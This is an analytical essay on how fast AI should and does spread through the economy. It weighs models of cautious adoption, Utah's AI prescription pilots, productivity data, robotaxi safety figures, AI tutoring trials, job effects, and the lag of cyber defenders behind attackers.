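Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn simply as time passes. Each sector of the economy uses an old technology of quality Q_O or a new one of quality Q_N, which improves faster. The new technology has disastrous uses with probability μ. If it does, the disaster arrives at a rate of λ per year, and every sector using the technology then suffers yearly damage of δ × Q_N, where δ varies between sectors. More capable technology therefore does more damage. With probability η, a sector that has switched can't switch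 back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe, so μ falls.

A planner who cares about everyone's welfare should switch a sector to the new technology when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

Here α is how well the technology suits the sector, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the two technologies. The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the yearly chance of a disaster that traps the sector, multiplied by what the sector would lose from then on. It would lose the old technology's output and also suffer damage greater than the new technology's output.

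The best path is therefore gradual. The least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first, and adoption typically speeds up as people become confident. In the paper's main example, people initially see a 20% chance of disaster, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors can't switch back. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

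Acemoglu and Lensman argue that, counterintuitively, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly, because the potential damage also grows faster, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with the enormous gains still to come. The delay applies mainly to dangerous sectors. With the example's numbers, the condition above implies that the safest sectors should switch after about 9 years if the technology grows at 3.8%, and after about 18 years if it grows at 2.6%. The 60-year figure is also sensitive to the growth rate. With a discount rate of 4%, permanent damage counts for 500 times its first year's value at 3.8% growth, but only about 71 times at 2.6%.

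The model is a reasonable argument for slow adoption, but only in sectors where the technology could do a lot of damage. Companies adopt too early, and sometimes in the wrong order, when they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for a social media platform. They show that a government can improve the outcome by letting low-damage sectors adopt freely and making the others wait. Ordinary organisational inertia is much less selective, and may delay harmless billing software as much as a risky medical tool.

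The model also fits some dangers better than others. In it, damage falls on sectors that have adopted the new technology. That describes a hospital using a bad diagnostic tool, but a hospital that has never used AI can still be the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack.

#### If people learn only by using AI

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans changed the assumption about learning. His model has two periods, and in each, society chooses how much AI to adopt, from 0 to 1. Full adoption brings a benefit b and, with probability μ, damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the amount of adoption, so society learns nothing if it adopts no AI.

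Suppose society can reverse its decision. If it adopts fully, it expects b − μd in the first period. In the second it keeps AI only if no harm appeared, which is worth (1 − μ)b. With β as the weight on the second period, adoption is worthwhile when

b − μd + β(1 − μ)b > 0, or μ < (1 + β)b / (d + βb)

(The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the last denominator, but its payoff formula gives a plus.) Without learning, society should adopt only if μ < b/d. The possibility of learning therefore makes some otherwise bad gambles worthwhile.

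If society can't reverse its decision, it must keep whatever it adopted in the first period. The table shows Gans's payoffs for b = 1, d = 4 and β = 0.9.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Adopt fully | Adopt fully | Adopt fully |
| 20% | Adopt fully | Adopt fully | Adopt about 69% |
| 27% | Don't adopt | Adopt fully | Adopt about 45% |
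| 35% | Don't adopt | Adopt fully | Don't adopt |
| 45% | Don't adopt | Don't adopt | Don't adopt |

When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn makes an optimist more cautious and can persuade a moderate pessimist to try some AI, but if adoption is reversible, the chance to learn is only a reason to go faster. The argument that slow adoption is better because it allows learning therefore depends largely on whether organisations can, in practice, stop using AI once they have started.

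Waiting looks better if laboratory testing can find the harm before adoption. In the example, with a 30% chance of harm and reversible adoption, adopting at once is worth 0.43, while waiting one period for a perfect laboratory test is worth 0.63. Waiting does as well as adopting at once if the test catches about 75% of harmful technologies. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, makes the same point about proposals to pause AI, which depend on being able to learn during the pause.

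Laboratory tests detect some harms much better than others. Gans notes that societies already test drugs and buildings before use, but that tests are less reliable when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Generative AI might demotivate students by making assessment harder, and later help them through personal tuition. A short trial could detect only the first effect. The Epic tool complicates this distinction, because predicting sepsis seems suited to laboratory testing, yet the internal test produced the wrong result.

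Gans also considers measures that reduce the damage itself, such as spending on cybersecurity and social insurance. If these halved the damage d in the example, society could adopt AI without any learning as long as the chance of harm was no more than 50%, up from 25%. The kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor want would therefore make the pace of adoption less important.

#### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

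In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can't scale it back. People learn about the technology both from the scaling and as time passes, since some side effects take years to appear. The company wants to expand more than society would want it to, because it either escapes some of the harm or gets an outsized share of the gains. It may also know things the regulator doesn't.

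The policy they recommend is a cap on the technology's scale in each period. If ℓ_t is the scale in period t and L_t is the cap, the company may choose any ℓ_t with

ℓ_(t−1) ≤ ℓ_t ≤ L_t

The regulator sets the caps at the scale it would choose itself using only public evidence, and revises them as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however keen it is to expand. If the number of possible scales is finite, this policy is also the only one with that guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

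The intuition is that a company slows down below the cap only if it has learned something worrying. The company is more eager to expand than society is, so anything that worries it enough to stop should worry society too. The regulator can therefore let the company decide when to slow down and focus on setting the cap.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend the model to cases where time allows people to reduce the danger, through new laws or safety research. The result still holds, and waiting becomes more valuable. This model is the closest of the three to the ordinary argument about time to adapt. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also think, with hindsight, that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments was premature, because further scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

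Nobody chose the pace of AI diffusion, and it doesn't speed up when the evidence is good or slow down when it is bad. Slow diffusion also restrains cautious hospitals more than reckless start-ups.

### When slower use delays discovery

Gans's model leads to the main objection to the argument that slow diffusion gives society time to adapt. If people discover harms only through use, slower adoption delays their discovery, and most of the extra time is wasted.

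A calculation shows when this objection works. If a product harms one user in 10,000, the first victim is, on average, the 10,000th user. The harm may appear immediately or only after two years.

| New users per year | Delay before harm shows | Time to first evidence | People harmed by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | None | 0.1 years | 1 |
| 10,000 | None | 1 year | 1 |
| 100,000 | 2 years | 2.1 years | 21 |
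| 10,000 | 2 years | 3 years | 3 |

The objection is right when the harm shows at once, because slower adoption then delays the discovery by most of a year and prevents no injuries. If the harm takes two years to show, adopting ten times more slowly still delays the discovery by less than a year, but it prevents 18 of the 21 injuries. In general, if a fraction p of users are harmed, r people start using the product each year and the harm takes T years to show, about 1 + prT people have been harmed by the time the first evidence appears. Slower adoption reduces r, which lowers that number only if T is more than zero.

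The time that institutions take to react has the same effect as T. If a regulator needs two years to withdraw a product, more people will start using it during those years, even if the first injury was obvious. Slow adoption therefore helps most when harms are delayed and regulators are slow, and least when a fault is obvious and the company can fix it overnight. It helps only if someone is recording harms, because otherwise no evidence will appear however slowly the product spreads.

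Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, argued for small-scale experiments that reveal harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. Utah is trying something close to this. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot there in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. It is Utah's first AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). An earlier pilot in the state only renewed existing ones.

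KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes a pilot in which patients pay $4.99, give basic health information and upload photographs of their faces. The system recommends a treatment for mild to moderate acne and checks on the patient every week. For the first 100 patients, a doctor reviews each recommendation before it goes to a pharmacy. For roughly the next 500, doctors review the prescriptions after the AI has issued them, and oversight then becomes lighter. A human clinician handles anything other than treatments applied to the skin.

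The legal terms also help the state to learn. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) suspends some rules for 12 months and states that this is not an endorsement. Nolla can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the system's outputs cause. It may share data with the state or state-vetted auditors for validation and evaluation. The company must also report monthly on the number of patients and any outcomes it has observed, according to the office's director, Zach Boyd. The office can then use what it learns to recommend changes to state law, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

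The pilot combines both kinds of learning in Gans's model. Nolla tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and the live stages can reveal problems that those tests missed. But the early stages are too small to rule out rare harms. If none of the first 100 patients is harmed, that is reasonable evidence (at the usual 95% level) that the true rate of harm is below about 3%. After 600 patients with no harm, the limit is about 0.5%. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would have about a 55% chance of not appearing among those 600. The staged design is good at catching common faults early, but rare ones will probably appear only after oversight has loosened, so later monitoring matters at least as much as the careful start.

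Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic shows how people can disagree about which tasks are minor enough to start with. Clinicians were to review the first 250 prescription renewals in each drug class before the AI could approve renewals in that class on its own, according to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The incidents reported so far ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to data described in a note by the law firm Hooper Lundy.

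Despite those ratings, Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) argued in May that renewing a prescription can't safely be considered low-risk, since someone may have to notice a new side effect, an overdue blood test or an interaction with another drug. Some of these problems take months to appear, and a slow start is most useful for harms of that kind. According to Boyd, the state included members of the licensing board when it prepared the acne pilot.

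## The case that slow diffusion forgoes benefits

The opposite worry is that delay also harms people. If a useful medical tool takes five extra years to reach most hospitals, some patients die whom it would have saved. Nobody can identify these patients, so they get much less attention than patients harmed by a faulty tool.

The loss depends on how long the average adopter waits. Suppose AI would eventually raise a country's yearly output by 5%, and obstacles make the average organisation adopt it four years later than it otherwise would. The country loses a total of 4 × 5%, or 20% of one year's output. If G is the yearly gain once everyone has adopted and c is the average delay in years, the total loss is c × G. This assumes that everyone eventually adopts and gains equally, and that later years count as much as earlier ones. If the technology does more harm than good, G is negative and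 the delay is a benefit.

### Why some countries adopt faster

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains more from a technology like electricity or computing by spreading it through many industries than by inventing it or dominating one new sector. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits America's rise largely to the spread of machine-based production, which American schools helped by training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers.

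Ding argues that a country's diffusion capacity (its ability to get a new technology into general use) depends heavily on how many people have the skills to apply it. The evidence is a few historical cases, so it can't show how much benefit would be lost if AI diffusion were delayed by a year. It does suggest that governments can influence how fast a technology spreads.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who draw on Ding's work, expect slow diffusion but don't welcome all of it. They write that progress isn't automatic, and they want governments to pay for things that make AI more useful, such as training and open public data. They think a government that adopts AI too quickly will lose people's trust, while one that adopts it too slowly may end up leaving basic functions to less accountable private companies. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they also say there is credible concern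 that rules for high-risk AI could lead to "runaway bureaucracy". They expect some organisations to have to learn separately how to use AI, because much of what an organisation knows is unwritten.

Some people who want faster adoption of AI think safety work can help bring it about. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, writes in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues that a shared understanding of AI's capabilities will build trust and enable adoption. According to the report's main text, misuse and malfunctions can put people off using AI. If that is right, some precautions shorten the average delay before people adopt it.

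### The productivity J-curve

When companies adopt a useful technology such as AI, statistics may at first show their productivity falling. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To get much out of a new technology, a company has to train staff, clean up its data and redesign how people work. These are investments, since they cost money now and pay off later, but national statistics mostly don't count them as such. They include the cost of the staff time but not the value of the asset that the staff are building.

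Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit of output a year. For two years, ten of them stop serving customers and prepare the company for AI.

| Year | Staff serving customers | Output of each | Measured output per employee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 90 | 1.05 | 0.945 |
| 3 | 100 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year, although everyone is as busy as before and ten people are building something valuable. In the third year it jumps by 22%, although the new system improved by only about 10% (from 1.05 to 1.15). The statistics understate productivity growth early on and overstate it later. Plotted over time, the dip and rise roughly form a J.

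For the economy as a whole, let u be uncounted investment as a share of measured output. True output is then (1 + u) times measured output. If u stays the same, measured output grows at the true rate, however large u is. So a dip in measured growth requires uncounted investment to grow faster than the rest of the economy.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) would have been 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017 if it had included uncounted investments linked to computer hardware and software. Electrification similarly involved long preparation and late gains.

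The J-curve is another reason a technology that pays off late can at first look much like one that never pays off. Telling them apart requires evidence that companies are making the hidden investments or that the later gains have arrived.

### National figures in 2026

Brynjolfsson thinks the productivity gains have begun to arrive and that the US is moving into the "harvest phase" of the curve, as Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. According to The Decoder, Brynjolfsson, who co-founded an AI consulting firm, estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas originally said that the gains found in individual studies weren't yet visible in national data. After a large upward revision in March 2026, Imas saw signs of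 them and reported that the economist Jason Furman now agreed with Brynjolfsson.

Productivity growth has since been respectable but no faster. Output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone it rose at an annualised 3.6%, although manufacturing productivity rose only 0.3%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

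The best sceptical analysis is CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by the economist Philip Luck. Productivity growth rose from about 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4% a year after 2022 because companies added far fewer hours of work, while output grew no faster than before. In the internet boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3% to 5% a year.

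Luck's explanation is that companies kept too many workers through 2020 and 2021, expecting demand to recover, and later let their workforces shrink gradually. The industries that kept the most surplus workers later slowed growth in hours the most. Luck also tested six measures of each industry's exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with the AI model Claude. None predicted which industries cut back on hours after 2022 or became more productive by 2024. Total factor productivity grew by just 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that excludes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder.

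This is fairly strong evidence that AI didn't cause the acceleration that began in 2022, but much weaker evidence about 2026, because the detailed industry figures stop in 2024. Luck accepts that AI may be significantly affecting individual firms in ways national data can't yet show.

Building AI can also raise growth without anybody using it well, because work on a new data centre counts towards output while the centre is still under construction. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) attributes most of the 12.7% growth in investment to AI.

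British output per hour rose 2.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles in *Q3 2026*, with output up 2.0% and hours down 0.5%. But this was the first release to use a new way of estimating hours, and the older survey-based method gives slower productivity growth.

National figures are unlikely to settle the matter soon, as a rough calculation shows. In the survey of American workers described earlier, the share of work hours spent using generative AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in just under two years. In August 2026, workers saved about 0.4 hours for each hour of use. At that ratio, time saved as a share of all work hours grew by about half a percentage point a year. Even if workers had used all the saved time to produce more, these savings would have added only about 0.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth. That would be a valuable gain,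 but productivity growth often varies by more than that for unrelated reasons.

### What companies report

Surveys of executives avoid some of this noise by asking about AI's effects directly. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 senior finance executives in the US near the end of 2025. They asked how much AI had changed each company's revenue and employment, and calculated

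productivity growth from AI = revenue growth from AI − employment growth from AI

If AI raises revenue by 1.5% and cuts staff by 0.3%, for example, revenue per worker rises by about 1.8%. The average gain calculated this way was 0.6% for 2025, and executives' expectations implied 1.8% for 2026. Executives reported larger gains than these when asked directly about output per worker.

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects the J-curve, in which staff already work better but the extra revenue comes later. They note that the gains executives reported for 2025 closely match those implied by the same executives' revenue and employment forecasts for 2026. But executives who have bought AI tools may overrate them in both, so actual revenue for 2026 would be a much better test.

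Their spending figures also fit the J-curve rather badly. The median large company expected to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median small company $357, mostly on subscriptions, services and training. Although these sums may leave out a lot of staff time, they suggest that the typical company has barely begun the expensive reorganisation that is supposed to cause the dip.

The revenue figures may also overstate the gain to the whole economy. In the survey, productivity gains were correlated with using AI to improve products and to reach or serve customers better. An insurer that uses AI to win customers from a rival raises its own revenue per worker but lowers the rival's.

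The international survey by Yotzov and colleagues found smaller effects. Nine in ten executives said AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. The executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, less than the finance executives expected for 2026 alone. The two surveys took place at about the same time. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* dates the international answers to between November 2025 and January 2026. The samples and questions differ, but a gap this wide suggests that executives' answers involve considerable guesswork.

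### Slow diffusion or small effects?

None of these figures distinguishes slow diffusion from small effects, because AI's total effect is roughly the share of work it reaches multiplied by the gain where people use it. A total gain of 0.6% could mean that AI improves 6% of work by 10%, or 60% of work by 1%. In the first case, spreading the same tools to all work might bring a gain of up to 10%, so slow diffusion forgoes a great deal. In the second, it forgoes very little because most of the gain has already happened.

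Studies of individual workers help distinguish the two cases because they measure the gain where people use AI. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues an hour. That gain, combined with the small share of work hours in which people use AI, makes the first case more plausible than the second.

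People probably adopt AI first where it helps most, so using it for another tenth of work is likely to bring a smaller gain than the first tenth did. Baslandze and colleagues found that companies investing in AI reported larger gains than those that didn't, but that each extra dollar made only a modest difference. That could mean that returns diminish quickly, or that the biggest spenders are still in the temporary productivity dip that can follow adoption. The evidence supports sizeable benefits in some jobs but doesn't yet show how far they extend.

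### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars allow a better estimate of the harm from delay, because the benefit is easy to count. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all work for the robotaxi company Waymo, report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024, or about 108 a day.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. The company reports that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had in the same five metropolitan areas, a difference of 841 crashes. This implies about 185 injury crashes instead of roughly 1,030. The company also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

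*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also found a large benefit. The researchers read reports of 977 incidents involving highly automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024. For the 736 that were crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes that met this standard per mile than human drivers in the same places. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. The mileage figures still came from Waymo, because no national rule requires companies to publish them.

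Evidence about deaths is thinner. American drivers kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, or about three in 270 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had killed no one over that distance, the difference would only just be statistically significant. The cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance, as analysts pointed out to Quartz (2026), so their record provides little evidence about safety on country roads at night.

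#### Waiting for a nearly perfect car

Researchers at the policy institute RAND asked how safe self-driving cars should be before people could buy them. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model whose inputs include how widely the cars are adopted, how much they change people's travel, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them. *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* describes how the researchers used the model to compare 500 scenarios.

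Kalra and Groves compared a policy of allowing autonomous vehicles on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in the long run under every combination of conditions they modelled. The difference was thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

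A much cruder model shows where a result like this comes from. In each year,

lives saved = 39,345 × share of driving that is automated × safety improvement

Suppose the automated share of driving rises by 2.5 percentage points a year after release until it reaches half. With early release, the cars start 10% safer than people and improve steadily to 90% safer over ten years, and cars already on the road improve too. With the cautious policy, the cars are released five or ten years later but are 90% safer from the first day. The table shows how many more lives early release saves over 30 years, with a minus sign where waiting saves more.

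| Assumption about early release | Compared with waiting 10 years | Compared with waiting 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As described | 164,000 | 75,000 |
| Early crashes frighten people, so the cars spread half as fast | 16,000 | −73,000 |
| The cars never become more than 10% safer | −138,000 | −226,000 |

In the first row, early release saves only about 31,000 of the 164,000 lives during the first ten years, when the cars are few and not yet very good. It saves the rest later, because many more automated cars are on the road by the time they have become very safe. So the case for early release depends mostly on the cars improving and continuing to spread.

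It is reasonable to assume that self-driving cars will improve, since companies can update their software, but it is less certain that they will spread steadily. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and end whole programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

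Extra travel can also cancel a small safety gain. If cars cause 10% fewer deaths per mile but are so convenient that people travel 12% further, deaths rise by 0.8%, because 0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008.

Waymo's cars are now well past the 10% mark, so most of the harm from delay comes from slow expansion. All its driverless miles so far amount to less than 0.01% of one year's driving in the US. If equally good cars did a tenth of American driving and cut deaths in that share by 80%, they would save about 3,100 lives a year, and reaching that level two years later would mean about 6,300 more deaths. This estimate extrapolates from city robotaxis to much more varied roads, so the true figure could be much lower.

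### Medicine, and the avoidable part of a delay

Medical AI often takes another three to five years to go from good research results to wide use. If a diagnostic tool would save 1,000 lives a year once every hospital had it, a four-year delay would mean 4,000 more deaths.

However, hospitals and regulators spend some of those years finding out whether the tool works. Patients would have lost very little from a longer wait for Epic's sepsis tool, which missed two-thirds of cases. The loss from slow diffusion therefore comes only from delays in which nobody learns anything, such as when a contract sits untouched for a year or a second hospital repeats a trial the first has already done well.

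### When earlier adoption does harm

Airbags are a useful precedent because early designs could injure some of the people they were meant to protect. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that inflating airbags had killed 320 people by January 2009, and that frontal airbags had saved 50,457 lives by 2017. Waiting for a harmless airbag would have been a serious mistake. But manufacturers still had to notice the deaths and improve the design, and people could count both the deaths and the lives saved.

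AI tutors show how uncertain the sign of G can be. Three randomised trials from 2026 had quite different results.

- Google DeepMind, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, reported that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That is more than a year of typical progress there, though stronger students gained most.
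- Oreopoulos and Low, in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Khan Academy's practice software produced small gains with an AI tutor and similar gains without one, and students seldom used the tutor.
- Liu and colleagues, in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, worked with 30 instructors at an American university. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course.

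A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class up to about the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 would move that student down to about the 36th. The trials differ in the students' age, the tutor and the measure of success, so they can't show that teacher-led use explains the different results. But they make it hard to defend a general rule that schools should adopt AI tutors faster, because a year's delay would have denied the pupils in Sierra Leone a large gain while sparing the American university students a loss.

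The Tennessee result also matters for governments that want faster adoption, because buying access for every school is quick but achieves little if pupils don't use the tutor.

### Jobs that last longer

Slow adoption also postpones job losses, which so far appear small. The finance executives' answers imply that AI would reduce American employment by about 502,000 jobs (95% confidence interval 262,000 to 741,000) in 2026, or less than 0.4% of the workforce. Half of the companies said AI wouldn't replace any roles. Large companies expected to cut jobs and small ones to add a few. Executives in the four-country survey expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected a 0.5% increase.

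Based on the finance executives' expectations, delaying the AI use they planned for 2026 by a year would preserve about half a million jobs for that year and forgo a rise of roughly 1.8% in revenue per worker. In monetary terms, the delay appears to lose more than it saves, even if the true gain to the economy is well below 1.8%.

But delay mostly helps different people from those it hurts. Companies expect routine clerical work to shrink by more than two percentage points as a share of their workforce by 2028, with the largest cuts at large firms. A bookkeeper who keeps a job for another year because adoption is slow benefits from the delay. Cheaper or better services won't make up for a lost salary unless somebody arranges compensation or retraining.

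## The case that attackers adopt AI before defenders

A criminal group can try a new AI system on the day it comes out, while a hospital's security team usually needs a budget, a contract and several people's approval first. If this difference is typical, attackers have a shorter adoption lag than defenders, which opens an exposure window. Most people who make this argument work in cybersecurity, and they base it more on each side's incentives and institutions than on what AI can do.

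### Why attacks are easier to automate

Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), set out the argument in the NCSC blog post *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026). The post is about agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Chismon starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political.

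An attacker gets a clear signal of success, because an attack either works or doesn't. This suits an AI agent, which can try something, see the result and try again without asking anyone. Defensive work often has no clear success state, according to a summary of Martin's (2026) post *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. If a security team changes a firewall rule and then sees no attack for a month, the rule may have worked, or nobody may have attacked.

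Failure also does far more harm to defenders than to attackers. Ellis (2026) points out in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* that an attacker who makes 1,000 automated attempts and fails 997 times still succeeds three times. Defenders work on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off everyone's remote access and cause the very disruption they were trying to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it.

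A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose an automated action brings a gain B if it works and does harm H if it goes wrong, and it works with probability p. It is worth taking when pB > (1 − p)H, which rearranges to

p > H / (B + H)

An attacker who succeeds three times in 1,000 still comes out ahead if each failure loses them less than about 0.3% of what a success gains. A defender who loses nine times as much from a mistake as they gain from a success needs a system that works more than 90% of the time. Both might buy the same AI model, but the defender has to wait for a much more reliable version. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) also argues that attackers can tolerate unreliable AI more easily than defenders, especially if the attackers don't care about collateral damage.

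Chismon suggests that defenders start with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and judge each use by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Most of these are ways to keep H small. But Chismon accepts that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough, and warns organisations not to wait for them.

### What slows defenders down

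Chismon's argument would apply even to a rich and well-run company. Most organisations have other delays on top, and these have separate causes.

Procurement is one reason defenders may adopt AI later than attackers. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that buying AI and security tools can involve long delays, as can hiring. Even small purchases compete with a company's other spending. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, picks out everyday examples from the NCSC post, such as getting someone to pay to replace an ageing server. Security is only one of a company's costs, whereas attacking is the attacker's whole business. Lohn suggests that organisations could avoid some of the procurement delay by approving a product line once and then receiving every new version automatically.

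Compliance takes time even when defenders have enough money. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer complains that security has become bureaucratic, focused more on following rules than on practical protection. Staff who have to document and justify every change will make fewer changes.

Old software causes delays that a manager's approval can't remove. Ellis describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because a program on it depends on something older than the iPhone. Suppliers can add to the delays. In 2014, researchers found a serious flaw called Heartbleed in widely used encryption software. The fix was simple, and web servers got it quickly. But the software was also inside products such as industrial control systems, whose owners had to wait for each manufacturer to rebuild and test the product. This took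 weeks, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, and never happened where the manufacturer had gone out of business. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames some of the current exposure on years of buying "tech on the cheap".

Security staff are scarce too. If a wave of attacks makes many companies take security seriously at once, they will all try to hire the same few people. AI can probably do more to relieve this shortage than to address the other causes of delay. Lohn expects reliable AI agents to help where patches are late only because too few people are working through a long list.

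Fear of outages can delay a patch even when someone is free to install it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and grounded flights. Withers expects attackers to get faster at exploiting the flaws that new patches reveal, pushing defenders towards installing patches automatically and making another such incident more likely. AI could reduce this fear if it could reliably predict which updates are safe.

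Withers adds cost as a possible cause, separate from bureaucracy. The best AI is expensive to run, and a defender has to run it across every system while an attacker can pick a few. Suppose an attacker can afford to examine five systems with the best model, and a defender has 5,000. Withers reports that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a defender with the attacker's budget would have to wait three years to cover all 5,000 systems to the same standard. A defender with 100 times that budget would have to wait one year. In either case, the attacker may have a better model by then.

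### Organisations that lag in security

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, argues that the usual debate about whether AI favours attack or defence is about the wrong organisations. A company like Google knows that serious attackers will target it, spends accordingly and can change its systems quickly. Most companies aren't like this. In a 2025 UK government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication.

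Murphy and Stone start from Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's result that extra investment by both sides helps the attacker when both invest little, and the defender when both invest a lot. A toy calculation shows why. Suppose a system has 100 flaws. Attackers find each one with probability a, and defenders find and fix each one with probability d. If these chances are independent, attackers can use 100 × a × (1 − d) flaws on average.

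| Share of flaws attackers find | Usable flaws if defenders find the same share | Usable flaws if defenders stay at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 45 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 |

Defenders who keep pace with attackers become more vulnerable for a while and then recover, while those who stand still keep getting more vulnerable. If 80 organisations in 100 keep pace and 20 don't, the average number of usable flaws per organisation falls from 29 to about 23 as attackers go from finding half the flaws to finding 90%. Anyone watching the average would think security was improving, even though usable flaws at each of the 20 laggards would have risen from 45 to 81.

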